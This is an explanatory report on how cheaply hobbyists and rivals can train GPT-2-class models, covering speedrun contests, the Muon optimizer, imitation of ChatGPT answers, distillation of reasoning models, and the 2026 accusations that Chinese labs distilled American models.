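*Physics of Language Models* (2024) used invented facts in a fixed form, such as a country, the word "capital" and a city, to measure how much knowledge a model can store. It found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A model with 7 billion parameters could therefore hold 14 billion bits, which the researchers estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. The figure of 3.6 bits from Morris and colleagues in the previous section is higher partly because it measures how much random data a model can memorise, rather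 than how much factual knowledge it can store and retrieve.

At 2 bits per parameter, the GPT-2 baseline can store 196 million bits. Picking one property out of a thousand takes about 10 bits, so in principle the model could store nearly 20 million facts like the beaver's tail, if it stored nothing else. The BabyLM corpus probably contains far fewer, which suggests that models at this scale are limited mainly by a lack of examples rather than a lack of space. Space matters more for a model trained on the whole web. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* gives 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the plausible range for all such estimates, so even at 4 bits, a developer who wants a model to hold twice as many facts eventually needs twice as many parameters.

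Model size makes some difference even with 100 million words. Gülbahar and colleagues trained ordinary models from 13 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Scores on BLiMP, which tests grammar, levelled off early, while scores on COMPS, which tests knowledge of properties, kept rising at the larger data budgets. They suggest that COMPS depends more on memorised associations. Their recursive design helps check this by separating the amount of computation from the amount of storage. A recursive model with 124 million parameters beat an ordinary one with 1.22 billion on BLiMP, 80.1 to 79.7, but lost on COMPS, 58.7 to 60.7. The smaller model did about 70% more computation in training, which was enough to make up for having a tenth of the parameters on BLiMP but not on COMPS.

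### Using more compute on the same text

An ordinary language model passes each token through a stack of layers that each have their own parameters. A recursive one reuses a single layer, 16 or 24 times in these experiments. Each repetition adds computation but almost no parameters. To test whether this is a better use of compute than more passes over the corpus, Gülbahar and colleagues also trained ordinary models for many extra passes, until the total compute was about the same.

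| Corpus and model | Passes | Training compute (FLOP) | BLiMP | COMPS | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10M words, ordinary | 10 | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 70.1 | 52.6 | 12.5 |
| 10M words, ordinary | 146 | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ | 63.1 | 51.3 | 10.0 |
| 10M words, recursive | 10 | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ | 71.0 | 53.0 | 13.5 |
| 100M words, ordinary | 10 | 8.0 × 10¹⁸ | 79.7 | 60.7 | 50.0 |
| 100M words, ordinary | 50 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 74.6 | 58.7 | 36.7 |
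| 100M words, recursive | 10 | 4.4 × 10¹⁹ | 80.7 | 60.3 | 50.8 |

(LAMBADA asks for the missing last word of a passage, and counts an answer as right if it is among the model's top five guesses.)

The extra passes made the models worse on every test. The models were overfitting, learning the particular sentences of the corpus at the expense of patterns that hold elsewhere. Recursion did help, but not by much for the compute it used. With 10 million words, 15 times the compute added one point or less on each of the three tests. With 100 million, more than five times the compute added one point on BLiMP and slightly lowered the COMPS score. Going from 10 million words to 100 million added about 10 points on BLiMP, 8 on COMPS and 37 on LAMBADA. The extra words don't explain all of that gain, because the larger corpus could support a much larger model, which took several hundred times more compute.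 But at 10 million words there was no obvious way to use that much compute.

qlabs-eng's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is an open contest to reach the lowest loss on unseen text after training on 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words, from the public web collection FineWeb. Entrants can train on the data as many times as they like, and one track has almost no limit on compute. The first entry, in February 2026, reached a loss of 3.402 after 47 minutes on eight H100 chips and cost about $12. By late April the record was 3.001, after 68 hours on 32 of the same chips. That lowered perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among, from about 30 to about 20.

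That took about 350 times as much chip time. In a separate track limited to one hour on eight chips, contestants got the loss down to 3.195 over the same two months, mostly by improving the model's design and the training procedure. So about half of the total improvement needed hardly any more compute than the first entry, while the other half took roughly 280 times as much.

Two techniques account for much of Slowrun's gain from the extra compute. One is very strong weight decay, which constantly pulls the parameters towards zero and makes it harder for a model to memorise particular sentences. A model with 2.7 billion parameters outperformed one with 1.4 billion only when strong weight decay was used. Gülbahar and colleagues used a far weaker setting (0.1 for most parameters, against 1.6 in the first Slowrun entry), which may partly explain why their largest models and extra passes did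 so badly. They say they could not tune every combination.

The other technique is to train many models and average their predictions. One of the later records used 20. This works well in a contest judged on loss, but it makes a service expensive to run because every model has to process every token. A developer could train a single model to imitate the group, though quality would probably drop somewhat.

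Trhlik and colleagues describe an earlier BabyLM team that trained its model for 1,500 passes over the data, before the contest limited them. This took about as much chip time as Google's BERT, a 2018 model whose corpus had about 3 billion tokens. The result was among the best BabyLM models of its day, though Trhlik and colleagues call it overfitted. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the winners of the first contest scored higher than Llama 2 in the organisers' evaluation. That result reflects the limits of the tests as much as the quality of the small models, since Llama 2 could do many things that they could not.

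### Data as a protection for frontier labs

A large corpus gives a lab no competitive advantage in common grammar. Anyone can collect 100 million words, and the ordinary 1.22-billion-parameter model above took less than 18 hours to train on a single A100 chip. For some years, labs have been unable to charge for a model just because it writes grammatical sentences.

Models need far more text to learn facts, but most of that text is public. A rival can download 900,000 mentions of egg-laying platypuses, for example. A lab would be better protected by a corpus full of things the public web rarely or never mentions, such as an aircraft manufacturer's repair records or specialists' reasoning through real cases. More compute won't help a model learn a repair procedure that is neither in its training text nor deducible from it. The BabyLM and Slowrun experiments didn't test this kind of material,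 so the case for it rests on the argument about frequency rather than on a measurement. The protection is also weaker if the owner of the records is willing to sell them to several labs or let any model search them to answer a question.

The Slowrun results make data look less like a bottleneck, but this may not help small competitors, because the gains required spending hundreds of times more on computing. Frontier labs can afford that more easily than anyone else, and if they run short of new text, the same methods could let them get more out of the text everyone already has. qlabs-eng calls it "an open empirical question" whether the gains would hold at the scale of a frontier lab, whose corpus is more than 100,000 times larger than the one in the contest.

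## Training a GPT-2-class model at home and on a rented machine

The BabyLM and Slowrun contestants were limited to a small corpus. Hobbyists without that restriction can download more public web text than they could ever train on, so they are limited by hardware instead. Many of them compare their models with GPT-2, because OpenAI published its parameters and anyone can run it beside a new model. "As good as GPT-2" is ambiguous, though, because the GPT-2 models range from 124 million to about 1.5 billion parameters, and the largest is far more capable than the smallest.

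The hardware a hobbyist uses also matters. An RTX 3090 is a consumer card that fits in a gaming PC and has 24 gigabytes of memory. An H100 is a data-centre card with 80 gigabytes. Few individuals own one, but anyone can rent a machine with eight of them for about $24 an hour.

### Two days on a gaming card

*Writing an LLM from scratch, part 28* describes the 48-hour training run on an RTX 3090 mentioned in the first section. Giles Thomas had been working through a textbook on building language models, which has readers train a toy model and then download OpenAI's finished parameters. In late 2025 he tried to do the full training at home instead.

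The model follows the design of the smallest GPT-2. It has 163 million parameters instead of 124 million because GPT-2 uses one vocabulary table to both read and predict tokens, while Thomas's model uses two, each with 38.6 million parameters. Following the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, Thomas trained the model on about 3.28 billion tokens from FineWeb, which took about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. At full numerical precision, the card processed about 12,600 tokens a second, so training would have taken nearly three days. Rounding some of the numbers to 16 bits raised the speed to 19,900 tokens a second and cut the training time to 44 hours, plus four hours for testing during the run.

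OpenAI never published the length of its GPT-2 training run. Thomas estimates from a later report on GPT-2 that it was trained on 419 billion tokens, in about 41 passes over a corpus of 10 billion. That is about 130 times as many tokens as the home model was trained on, and about 100 times the compute. The gaming card would have needed eight months for that run.

To compare the models as assistants, Thomas briefly fine-tuned each one on the same question-and-answer examples, then had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 mark their replies to 110 new questions.

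| Model | Loss on unseen FineWeb text | Score for answers (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Home model, FineWeb | 3.94 | 16.1 |
| Home model, FineWeb-Edu | 4.16 | 15.2 |
| Home model, FineWeb-Edu, two more days | 4.13 | 16.6 |
| GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) | 3.50 | 20.4 |
| GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) | – | 38.4 |

The loss column favours the first home model because it trained on FineWeb, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users had linked to. GPT-2 small's loss was still 0.44 lower, a perplexity of 33 against 51. The gap in the answers was narrower, mainly because both models answered badly. Asked which type of cloud goes with thunderstorms, the home model replied, "A thunder storm is a type of thunder." When Thomas asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, both models named Robert Frost. He suspects this came from the extra training, which included a question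 about one of Frost's poems. GPT-2 medium correctly named Jane Austen.

Thomas had first used a small Llama 3 model as the judge. It gave one answer partial credit for mentioning cumulonimbus clouds, which appeared only in the answer key. GPT-5.1 didn't make that mistake in any of the cases Thomas saw. With 110 questions, though, the differences among the three home models are too small to rank them.

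Thomas expected the second run, which used the educational pages of FineWeb-Edu, to give better answers, but it didn't. The model reached a loss of 3.693 on unseen text from FineWeb-Edu. Another two days of training on new pages lowered the loss to 3.661.

The scaling formula in the first section predicts that doubling the compute at this scale should lower the loss by about 0.15, so Thomas's smaller gain doesn't show that home training had reached its limit. The formula assumes that a developer splits the extra compute between more text and a bigger model, but Thomas could only add text. At one point in the training, the loss also jumped from about 3.6 to 7.5 before recovering. Thomas lists other likely weaknesses. OpenAI adjusted its model's parameters after every 512 passages of text, but the gaming card only had room for six. Thomas also kept the size of the adjustments constant, whereas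 the Chinchilla researchers gradually reduced theirs. Part of the gap with GPT-2 small therefore probably came from the training method and not from the card.

The card limits the size of the model. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model ten times as large needs ten times as much text and so a hundred times the compute, which would lengthen training from 44 hours to six months. Memory is a second limit. During training at full precision, each parameter takes up 4 bytes for its value, 4 for its latest correction and 8 for the two running averages that the usual optimizer keeps. At 16 bytes each, the 1.5 billion parameters of the largest GPT-2 would fill all 24 gigabytes of the card's memory, leaving no room to process any text. Programmers can get around this by moving some of the numbers into the computer's main memory, though this slows training.

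### Eight rented cards

Most people who want to match the largest GPT-2 therefore rent a machine. *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, is a compact set of programs for training such a model. It covers every stage from cutting text into tokens to a web page where the user can chat with the finished model. At its launch in October 2025, four hours of training on eight H100s, for about $100, produced a model with 561 million parameters. In a blog post on the launch, also titled *nanochat*, Willison (2025) asked the model to talk about dogs. It replied in good English, claiming to be a veterinary doctor who had worked with more than a thousand of them. Karpathy compares chatting with the model to talking to a kindergartener.

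That model trained on 11.2 billion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. Each H100 must therefore have done at least 16 times as much work per second as Thomas's card. At the same pace, the rented machine would finish Thomas's run in about 20 minutes, for $8. The gaming card draws up to 350 watts, so two days of training use about 17 kilowatt-hours, which cost a few dollars in most places. For a model this small, training at home saves very little money even for someone who already owns the card. The rented machine's advantage is speed, which matters more for larger models. Karpathy's $100 model would take three weeks to train on the gaming card.

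Training a model to beat the largest GPT-2 at first took longer than four hours. Willison gives 12 hours for a model slightly better than GPT-2, which would cost $288. In January 2026 Karpathy opened a public leaderboard for the time needed to beat GPT-2's score on a measure called CORE. CORE averages 22 tests of knowledge, reasoning and language, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect performance scores 1. GPT-2 scores 0.2565.

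Karpathy calculated, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, that training GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000. OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours in 2019, when each chip cost $8 an hour to rent. On 29 January 2026 *nanochat* passed GPT-2's score in 3.04 hours for $73. The cost had fallen by a factor of about 590, or roughly 2.5 per year. Both figures cover a single successful run and leave out salaries and failed experiments, which would surely add far more to OpenAI's total, because in 2019 nobody had a working recipe to copy.

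The record then fell quickly. The table prices each run at $24 an hour.

| Date in 2026 | Hours on eight H100s | Cost | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | $73 | First entry, a model with 24 layers |
| 2 February | 2.91 | $70 | 26 layers, with part of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers |
| 5 February | 2.76 | $66 | About 1 million tokens per adjustment |
| 4 March | 2.02 | $48 | Different training text |
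| By 11 March | 1.80 | $43 | About 20 changes by AI agents |
| 14 March | 1.65 | $40 | More changes by AI agents |

The largest step, from 2.76 hours to 2.02, came from replacing FineWeb-Edu with ClimbMix, a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA. This cut training time by 27%, more than the two previous records combined. Thomas's change of dataset hadn't helped, so choosing better text evidently takes more than picking the more educational pages. Someone has to train models on the text to find out what works. NVIDIA published ClimbMix, so contestants only had to download it to benefit from that work. Frontier labs don't publish their datasets, so outsiders can't tell how much better those are.

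The last two records came from Karpathy's "autoresearch" program, in which AI agents propose changes to the code and test them. According to Apidog's *train your own chatgpt*, the agents experimented on 12-layer models that trained in five minutes, and the changes that helped then went into the full-sized model. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) describes about 20 improvements from the first two days, including adding a missing scaling factor in the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. RepoPilot, a guide to software projects, lists the 1.65-hour record as the most recent. At that speed, training costs about a thousandth of what it did in 2019.

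Hobbyists who spend more get a better model, though not in proportion. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes a project done in the evenings. Vergnes debugged the code on a consumer card, an RTX 5090, then trained the model for 43 hours on eight rented B200s, the data-centre generation after the H100. The model has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 65 billion tokens. Its CORE score of 0.384 is well above GPT-2's, and a *nanochat* model had scored 0.310 for about the same money. Going from $40 to $998 multiplied the cost by 25 and raised the score from about 0.25 to 0.384, out of a possible 1.

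Vergnes's run, which an individual can afford, took about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, nearly 500 times as many as Thomas's. At the same cost per operation, a run of 10²⁶, the largest in the first section's scaling table, would cost about $66 million, which only a well-funded company can afford. This estimate assumes that thousands of cards would work together as efficiently as eight, and it leaves out the experiments that come before such a run.

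### The NanoGPT speedrun

The *nanochat* leaderboard borrowed its format from an older contest, the NanoGPT speedrun. Since May 2024, contestants have raced to train a model to a loss of 3.28 on unseen FineWeb text using eight H100s. That target corresponds to GPT-2 small, not the 1.5-billion-parameter version. The starting code took 45 minutes to reach it. Judging by the comparison of the two cards above, the same work would take an RTX 3090 about four days. Thomas trained the FineWeb-Edu model for that long and ended at a loss of 3.66 on easier text, which also suggests that his training recipe could be improved.

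By March 2026, 36 people had set 77 records and cut the training time to 1.43 minutes, 31 times faster than at the start. At $24 an hour, that reduced the cost of a run from $18 to 57 cents.

The contest's code is public and every record comes with a description, so readers can trace where the ideas came from. Contestants imported some directly from a research paper or a software library, adapted others with substantial changes, and invented the rest. Imported ideas made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ones 3.0 times and invented ones 1.6 times. Speed-ups multiply, so together these account for the 31-fold gain, apart from rounding. Some of the imports took little ingenuity. For example, one record came from switching to FlexAttention, a newly released feature of the PyTorch programming library, which made training about 30% faster.

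Those proportions changed as the contest went on. Only one of the first 20 records relied on a new invention, compared with about a third of the later ones. The early contestants were catching up with published research, and after that they had to come up with their own ideas. Later gains were small. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes made during part of 2025, none of which saved more than about four seconds. Ten changed the model or how it trains and saved an estimated 19 seconds in total. The other six were plain engineering, such as fetching the next batch of text while the GPUs are still processing the last one, and saved about nine seconds.

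The list is limited as evidence because deciding whether an idea was adapted or invented takes judgement, and the contest keeps no record of failed attempts. The 57-cent figure also excludes nearly two years of work by those 36 people. That exclusion matters to anyone worried about moats, because a newcomer can download the result of that work and pay only the 57 cents.

Four of the 77 records are credited to an AI agent alongside a person, and one of those agents discovered that the program had been ignoring a setting for months. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that an automated system cut the training time from 79.7 seconds to 77.5. The company Prime Intellect ran agents on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of seconds, and cut off their internet access to see what they could come up with alone. None found a fundamentally new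 method, and the best results combined ingredients that resembled published ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models. Such agents make it cheaper to assemble a good recipe from known parts, but for now a rival who wants the best agents has to buy access to them from a frontier lab.

In the autumn of 2026 the record fell from 67.6 seconds to 39.9, and then to 6.7 on 28 October. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) explains how. The machine's ordinary processors had been mostly idle during training, so Brunborg used them to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of text. For a given run of tokens, the table lists the tokens that most often followed it. The model receives these as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

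The text used for scoring includes the line from *The Merchant of Venice* that begins "If you prick us, do we not". A small model is unlikely to have memorised it, but the table can supply "bleed" if the line occurs just once in the text it was built from. On passages like this, which occur between one and five times in the 37 billion tokens, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of 1% to 3%. With hints, the loss is 0.03 to 0.19, equivalent to a probability of 83% to 97%. Most of the overall gain comes from more ordinary material, such as stock phrases in birthday wishes and advertisements.

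This is a clever way to reach the target, but it makes the 6.7 seconds hard to compare with earlier times. Much of the improvement comes from the table, which stores repeated text that the model would otherwise have to learn. The BabyLM models lacked rare facts, so a way to look them up with little computation could be valuable. But the contest is a poor measure of how fast small models are improving, since by that measure they became six times better in a single day.

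### Why an old target gets cheap

Karpathy's post *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* attributes the 600-fold fall in GPT-2's cost to better hardware, software, algorithms and data. Almost all of these are for sale or free to download, so both hobbyists and frontier labs can use them. Hobbyists can train a 2019 model for less money, while labs can train a better model for the same money or more. A hobbyist can now match OpenAI's 2019 model for $73, but anyone who spends $43,000 today has 590 times that budget. If the 590-fold gain applied equally to larger budgets, $43,000 in 2026 would buy what $25 million bought in 2019.

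The same rate gives a rough idea of how long it takes to catch up with a given model. If costs fall by a factor of 2.5 each year, a developer who can spend 1/R of the original budget has to wait

years = ln(R) / ln(2.5)

A rival with a tenth of the budget would have to wait 2.5 years, and one with a hundredth would have to wait five. Someone with $1,000 could repeat the hypothetical $66 million run after about 12 years. The formula depends on a rate that comes from one old model. Karpathy thinks the rate is an underestimate even for that model, and the $40 run of March 2026 puts it nearer to 2.7. The rate for a recent model could be quite different. The rival would also be reproducing a model that was at the frontier when the wait began, and the leading labs will have moved on by the time it ends.

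Cheap GPT-2s therefore don't threaten anything a frontier lab now sells. A rival with a tenth of a lab's money is a more serious threat, particularly if customers are content with a model a couple of years old. It may not have to wait the full 2.5 years if it adopts good methods faster than average or finds its own.

### Muon and the secrecy of methods

The speedrun's best-known invention is Muon, an optimizer that produced its third record. The usual optimizer, Adam, computes the correction for each parameter separately. But most parameters in a language model belong to matrices, grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another, and the correction for a matrix is also a matrix. A few directions typically dominate this correction, so the model changes mostly in those directions and hardly at all in the others.

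Muon evens out the strengths of the directions in a correction matrix. Any such matrix M factors into UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain the directions and Σ contains their strengths. Muon replaces M with approximately UVᵀ, which keeps the directions but gives each a strength of about 1. A direction with a strength of 10 and another with a strength of 0.1 end up with about equal influence, so the model also learns from the weaker one.

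Computing U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon uses a shortcut called the Newton-Schulz iteration. It needs only matrix multiplication, the operation that graphics cards do fastest. Muon first shrinks the matrix until no strength exceeds 1. In the simplest version, each step then turns a strength s into 1.5s − 0.5s³. A strength of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 1.00, while a strength of 1 stays at 1. Muon uses a tuned formula that gets close enough to 1 in about five steps. Later contestants refined Muon for small gains. In Brunborg's list of records, a replacement for the Newton-Schulz step saved 0.4 seconds out of 149, and a variant called NorMuon saved 0.8 seconds out of 141.5.

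Researchers propose new optimizers all the time, but few prove useful. Keller Jordan, who maintains the speedrun's code, doubts that good results in a paper are evidence that an optimizer works. "I only trust speedruns," Jordan wrote, in a remark quoted in varunneal's blog post on Muon's development. A paper can make a new optimizer look good by comparing it with a badly tuned old one, whereas in the speedrun, people competing for the record have already worked on improving the old one.

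Small contests can favour tricks that work only on small models, but Muon also works on large ones. According to varunneal, Chinese developers used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large open-weight models released in 2025.

Muon shows that people outside the frontier labs can invent a method good enough for very large models, and that those labs' competitors will adopt it. Because Muon was public from the start, its spread isn't evidence that labs' secrets leak. But if a frontier lab had privately developed something like it, the lab would have lost that advantage when the speedrun's version became public, even if nobody had leaked anything. A public contest with clear scores and a run that costs less than a dollar gives many people the chance to discover a method that a lab is keeping secret.

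A public method can erase a lab's lead but can't put a competent lab behind, because the lab can read the speedrun's code too and add whatever it has kept to itself. The contest's history also suggests that secrecy slows outsiders somewhat. Contestants gained far more from importing published ideas than from inventing new ones, so they would have progressed more slowly if the originators had kept those ideas secret, and they will have less to import if the leading labs withhold more.

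Muon is also a single, unusual case among the 77 records. Many of the others save time only on an H100, or only on a model with 124 million parameters. The contest's training runs end within minutes, so they don't require knowing how to keep thousands of chips training one model for weeks. That is among the things a well-funded newcomer would most need to learn, and no hobbyist can discover it.

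## Training on a stronger model's answers

Hobbyists can train a model like GPT-2 from scratch, but not one like ChatGPT. In the spring of 2023, they took a large model that someone else had pretrained and fine-tuned it on ChatGPT's answers, which seemed to let them avoid the expensive part of training.

Meta announced LLaMA, in versions from 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023, and the weights leaked about a week later. LLaMA could continue a text but had not been trained to follow instructions. In mid-March, Stanford researchers released Alpaca, a LLaMA model fine-tuned on the outputs of an OpenAI model. Soon afterwards, a group from several universities released Vicuna, which they had trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT. The group claimed that Vicuna achieved 90% of ChatGPT's quality and cost $300 to train.

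A technique called LoRA made such projects even cheaper. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a model's matrices. LoRA leaves each matrix unchanged and trains two much thinner ones, whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, using two thin matrices of 4,096 by 8 reduces the numbers to train from 16.8 million to 65,536, a factor of 256. With LoRA, a programmer could repeat Alpaca's fine-tuning within hours on one gaming graphics card.

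### The "no moat" memo

These projects are the main evidence in the Google memo that Patel and Ahmad published that May. Luke Sernau, a senior engineer, wrote the memo and circulated it inside Google in early April, as Fortune (2023) reported.

Sernau argued that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. LoRA updates are cheap and can be added on top of one another, so many people can improve the same model without starting again. A lab that retrains a giant model from scratch loses these improvements. Sernau therefore expected small models that improve every week to overtake large ones that improve rarely. Outsiders would not be short of data, because small, well-chosen datasets worked, and people could build them by picking out an existing model's best responses. Sernau also argued that Google could not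 rely on secrecy, since its researchers regularly left for other companies, and that customers would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good.

Sernau concluded that Google should give away the weights of some small models and profit from owning the platform others build on, as it does with Chrome and Android. Sernau thought that OpenAI was in the same position and that open models would eventually overtake it unless it changed its approach.

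The argument's weak point is the claim that the open models were "about as good" as ChatGPT. Sernau wrote that the best of them were "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT", but the evidence was thin. Vicuna's developers had used GPT-4 to compare the answers, a method that Sernau called suspect. Koala, a $100 model from Berkeley, had a better test, in which people preferred its answers to ChatGPT's or had no preference more than half the time, but this measured only which answers people liked. The argument also takes the base model for granted, since both Vicuna and Koala were built on LLaMA, which Meta had already pretrained.

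### What the imitators had learned

The Koala team and one more colleague then tested whether models like Koala had really caught up, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). They gathered about 87,000 examples of ChatGPT's answers from ShareGPT, public chat servers and a research dataset. They then fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and the two smaller LLaMA models on between 300,000 and 150 million tokens of this data.

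About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

The researchers then ran three standard tests: MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions; HumanEval, a set of programming problems; and Natural Questions, which asks for facts found in Wikipedia. Fine-tuning on the broad collection of ChatGPT answers didn't improve the LLaMA models on any of them, and sometimes made them worse. Adding more answers didn't help, but starting from a larger base model did. These are the scores on Natural Questions:

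| Model | Before imitation | After broad ChatGPT data | After data resembling the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – | – |

For the right-hand column, ChatGPT wrote 6,000 short trivia questions with answers. Training on these closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger LLaMA and ChatGPT. Six thousand questions can't have covered many of the facts in the test, so the model probably learned to give short answers using knowledge from pretraining. This fits the view, shared by Gudibande and colleagues, that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use such knowledge.

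The imitators did acquire ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, the most heavily trained imitator 81%, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83%. When asked how one machine-learning algorithm, actor-critic, improves on an older one, REINFORCE, an imitator produced an overview, a bulleted list of differences and a closing summary, just as ChatGPT had. But its answer described the standard version of REINFORCE as using a separate "critic" for each action, when it has no critic. A crowd worker who doesn't know the subject would have trouble noticing the error.

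The reason is much the same as for the BabyLM models, which learned common grammar but missed rare facts. If half of ChatGPT's answers contain a list, 87,000 answers give the student more than 40,000 examples of when to make one, while a particular fact might appear once or never. The student also picks up GPT-style confidence quickly. Training on 20 million tokens was enough to raise the share of answers in an authoritative tone from 57% to 99%. ChatGPT learned the facts behind its answers in pretraining, which uses about a thousand times as much text as the imitators were trained on. Imitation can even do harm, because when a teacher's answer depends on a fact the student hasn't learned, the student learns to assert things it has no basis for.

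Gudibande and colleagues reached a conclusion about moats nearly opposite to Sernau's. They argued that a company with a much better pretrained model is fairly safe from imitation, but one that adds private fine-tuning data to an ordinary model is vulnerable. They noted that they had trained only on finished answers and had not used the stronger model to guide reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training reinforces the attempts that score well.

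### Copying the working as well as the answer

Reasoning models write out their working, often at length, before they answer. By early 2025 developers could train smaller models on this working, which was better training material than finished answers.

The answer to 17 × 24, 408, doesn't help a student model solve any other multiplication problem. A reasoning trace might show the stronger model splitting the problem into 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, adding the two, and checking the result. Splitting up a problem and checking the result are general methods that are useful in thousands of other problems, so the student can learn them from a manageable number of examples. In mathematics and programming, a computer can also check the final answer, so the developer can discard most of the traces with faulty reasoning.

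The best-known measurement comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report on its reasoning model R1 (January 2025). DeepSeek used R1 to produce most of a set of about 800,000 examples, then fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models on them. One of them, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, scored 55.5% on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is much more expensive to run but was not trained to reason at length, scored 9.3%.

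A second comparison in the report is more relevant to whether frontier labs can protect their lead. DeepSeek trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, without R1's examples, and it scored 47.0%. The same base model scored 72.6% when trained on R1's examples, not far below R1's own 79.8%. At that size, training on a stronger model's answers worked better than reinforcement learning and took far less compute.

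This is consistent with the 2023 result. The Qwen models had much stronger pretraining than LLaMA, and competition mathematics is nearly ideal for distillation because it needs few facts and a program can check the answers. Gudibande and colleagues had already found that narrow imitation works. The R1 models extended this to a narrow skill that is very useful, since the habits that help with mathematics also help with code. DeepSeek also had the advantage of owning the teacher, so it had all of R1's reasoning, whereas the American labs usually hide some or all of their models' reasoning from customers.

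### The allegations of 2026

In January 2025, soon after R1's release, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. The American labs made broader and more detailed accusations in February 2026. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House of Representatives committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs. Anthropic then accused DeepSeek, Moonshot (the maker of Kimi) and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February.

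Anthropic accepts distillation as a method and distils its own models to make cheaper ones. It objects to rivals who break its terms of service and its ban on use from China to copy what Claude does best, especially programming and using software tools. Some of the alleged uses go beyond imitating answers. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, roughly the method that Gudibande and colleagues did not test.

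The numbers grew over the year. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives the figures from a report Anthropic published in September. The figures cover different periods, so the last column shows each as a daily rate.

| Developer | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
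| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu, or Z.ai (GLM) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

If an exchange averages 1,000 tokens, Anthropic's February total for DeepSeek, about 150,000 exchanges, comes to 150 million tokens. That is as much as the largest dataset in the 2023 study, and training on that dataset left test scores flat. Well-targeted reasoning data is more useful per token than ordinary chats, but 150 million tokens seems unlikely to account for much of DeepSeek's general ability. Alibaba's alleged total would be about 150 billion tokens, a thousand times as much. That is plenty for post-training, but small beside the tens of trillions of tokens used to pretrain a large model.

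On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory in which they named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai and described distillation as the "core" of their strategy. The agencies also called DeepSeek's training cost figure of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek allegedly took. On 30 September, OpenAI separately accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

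The accused companies have said little. None of the three that Anthropic named in February had responded when TechInformed covered the story, and none of the six in the advisory answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and its commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". After Anthropic accused Alibaba in June, Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, argued that distillation is common throughout the industry and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". His remarks appeared in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published by the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

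The ladder remark has some force, because the American labs learned from text that other people wrote, often without asking. Fortune (2026) noted alongside Anthropic's complaint that the company had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over books, and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* makes a similar point about the lawsuits that other labs face. This affects how much sympathy the labs deserve, but not whether the distillation happened.

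Several Chinese developers probably trained on American models' outputs. Two competing labs reported it independently, and Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular researchers. But the labs have described their evidence without publishing most of it, and Anthropic has an interest in the claim because it has long supported chip export controls and argues that distillation strengthens the case for them.

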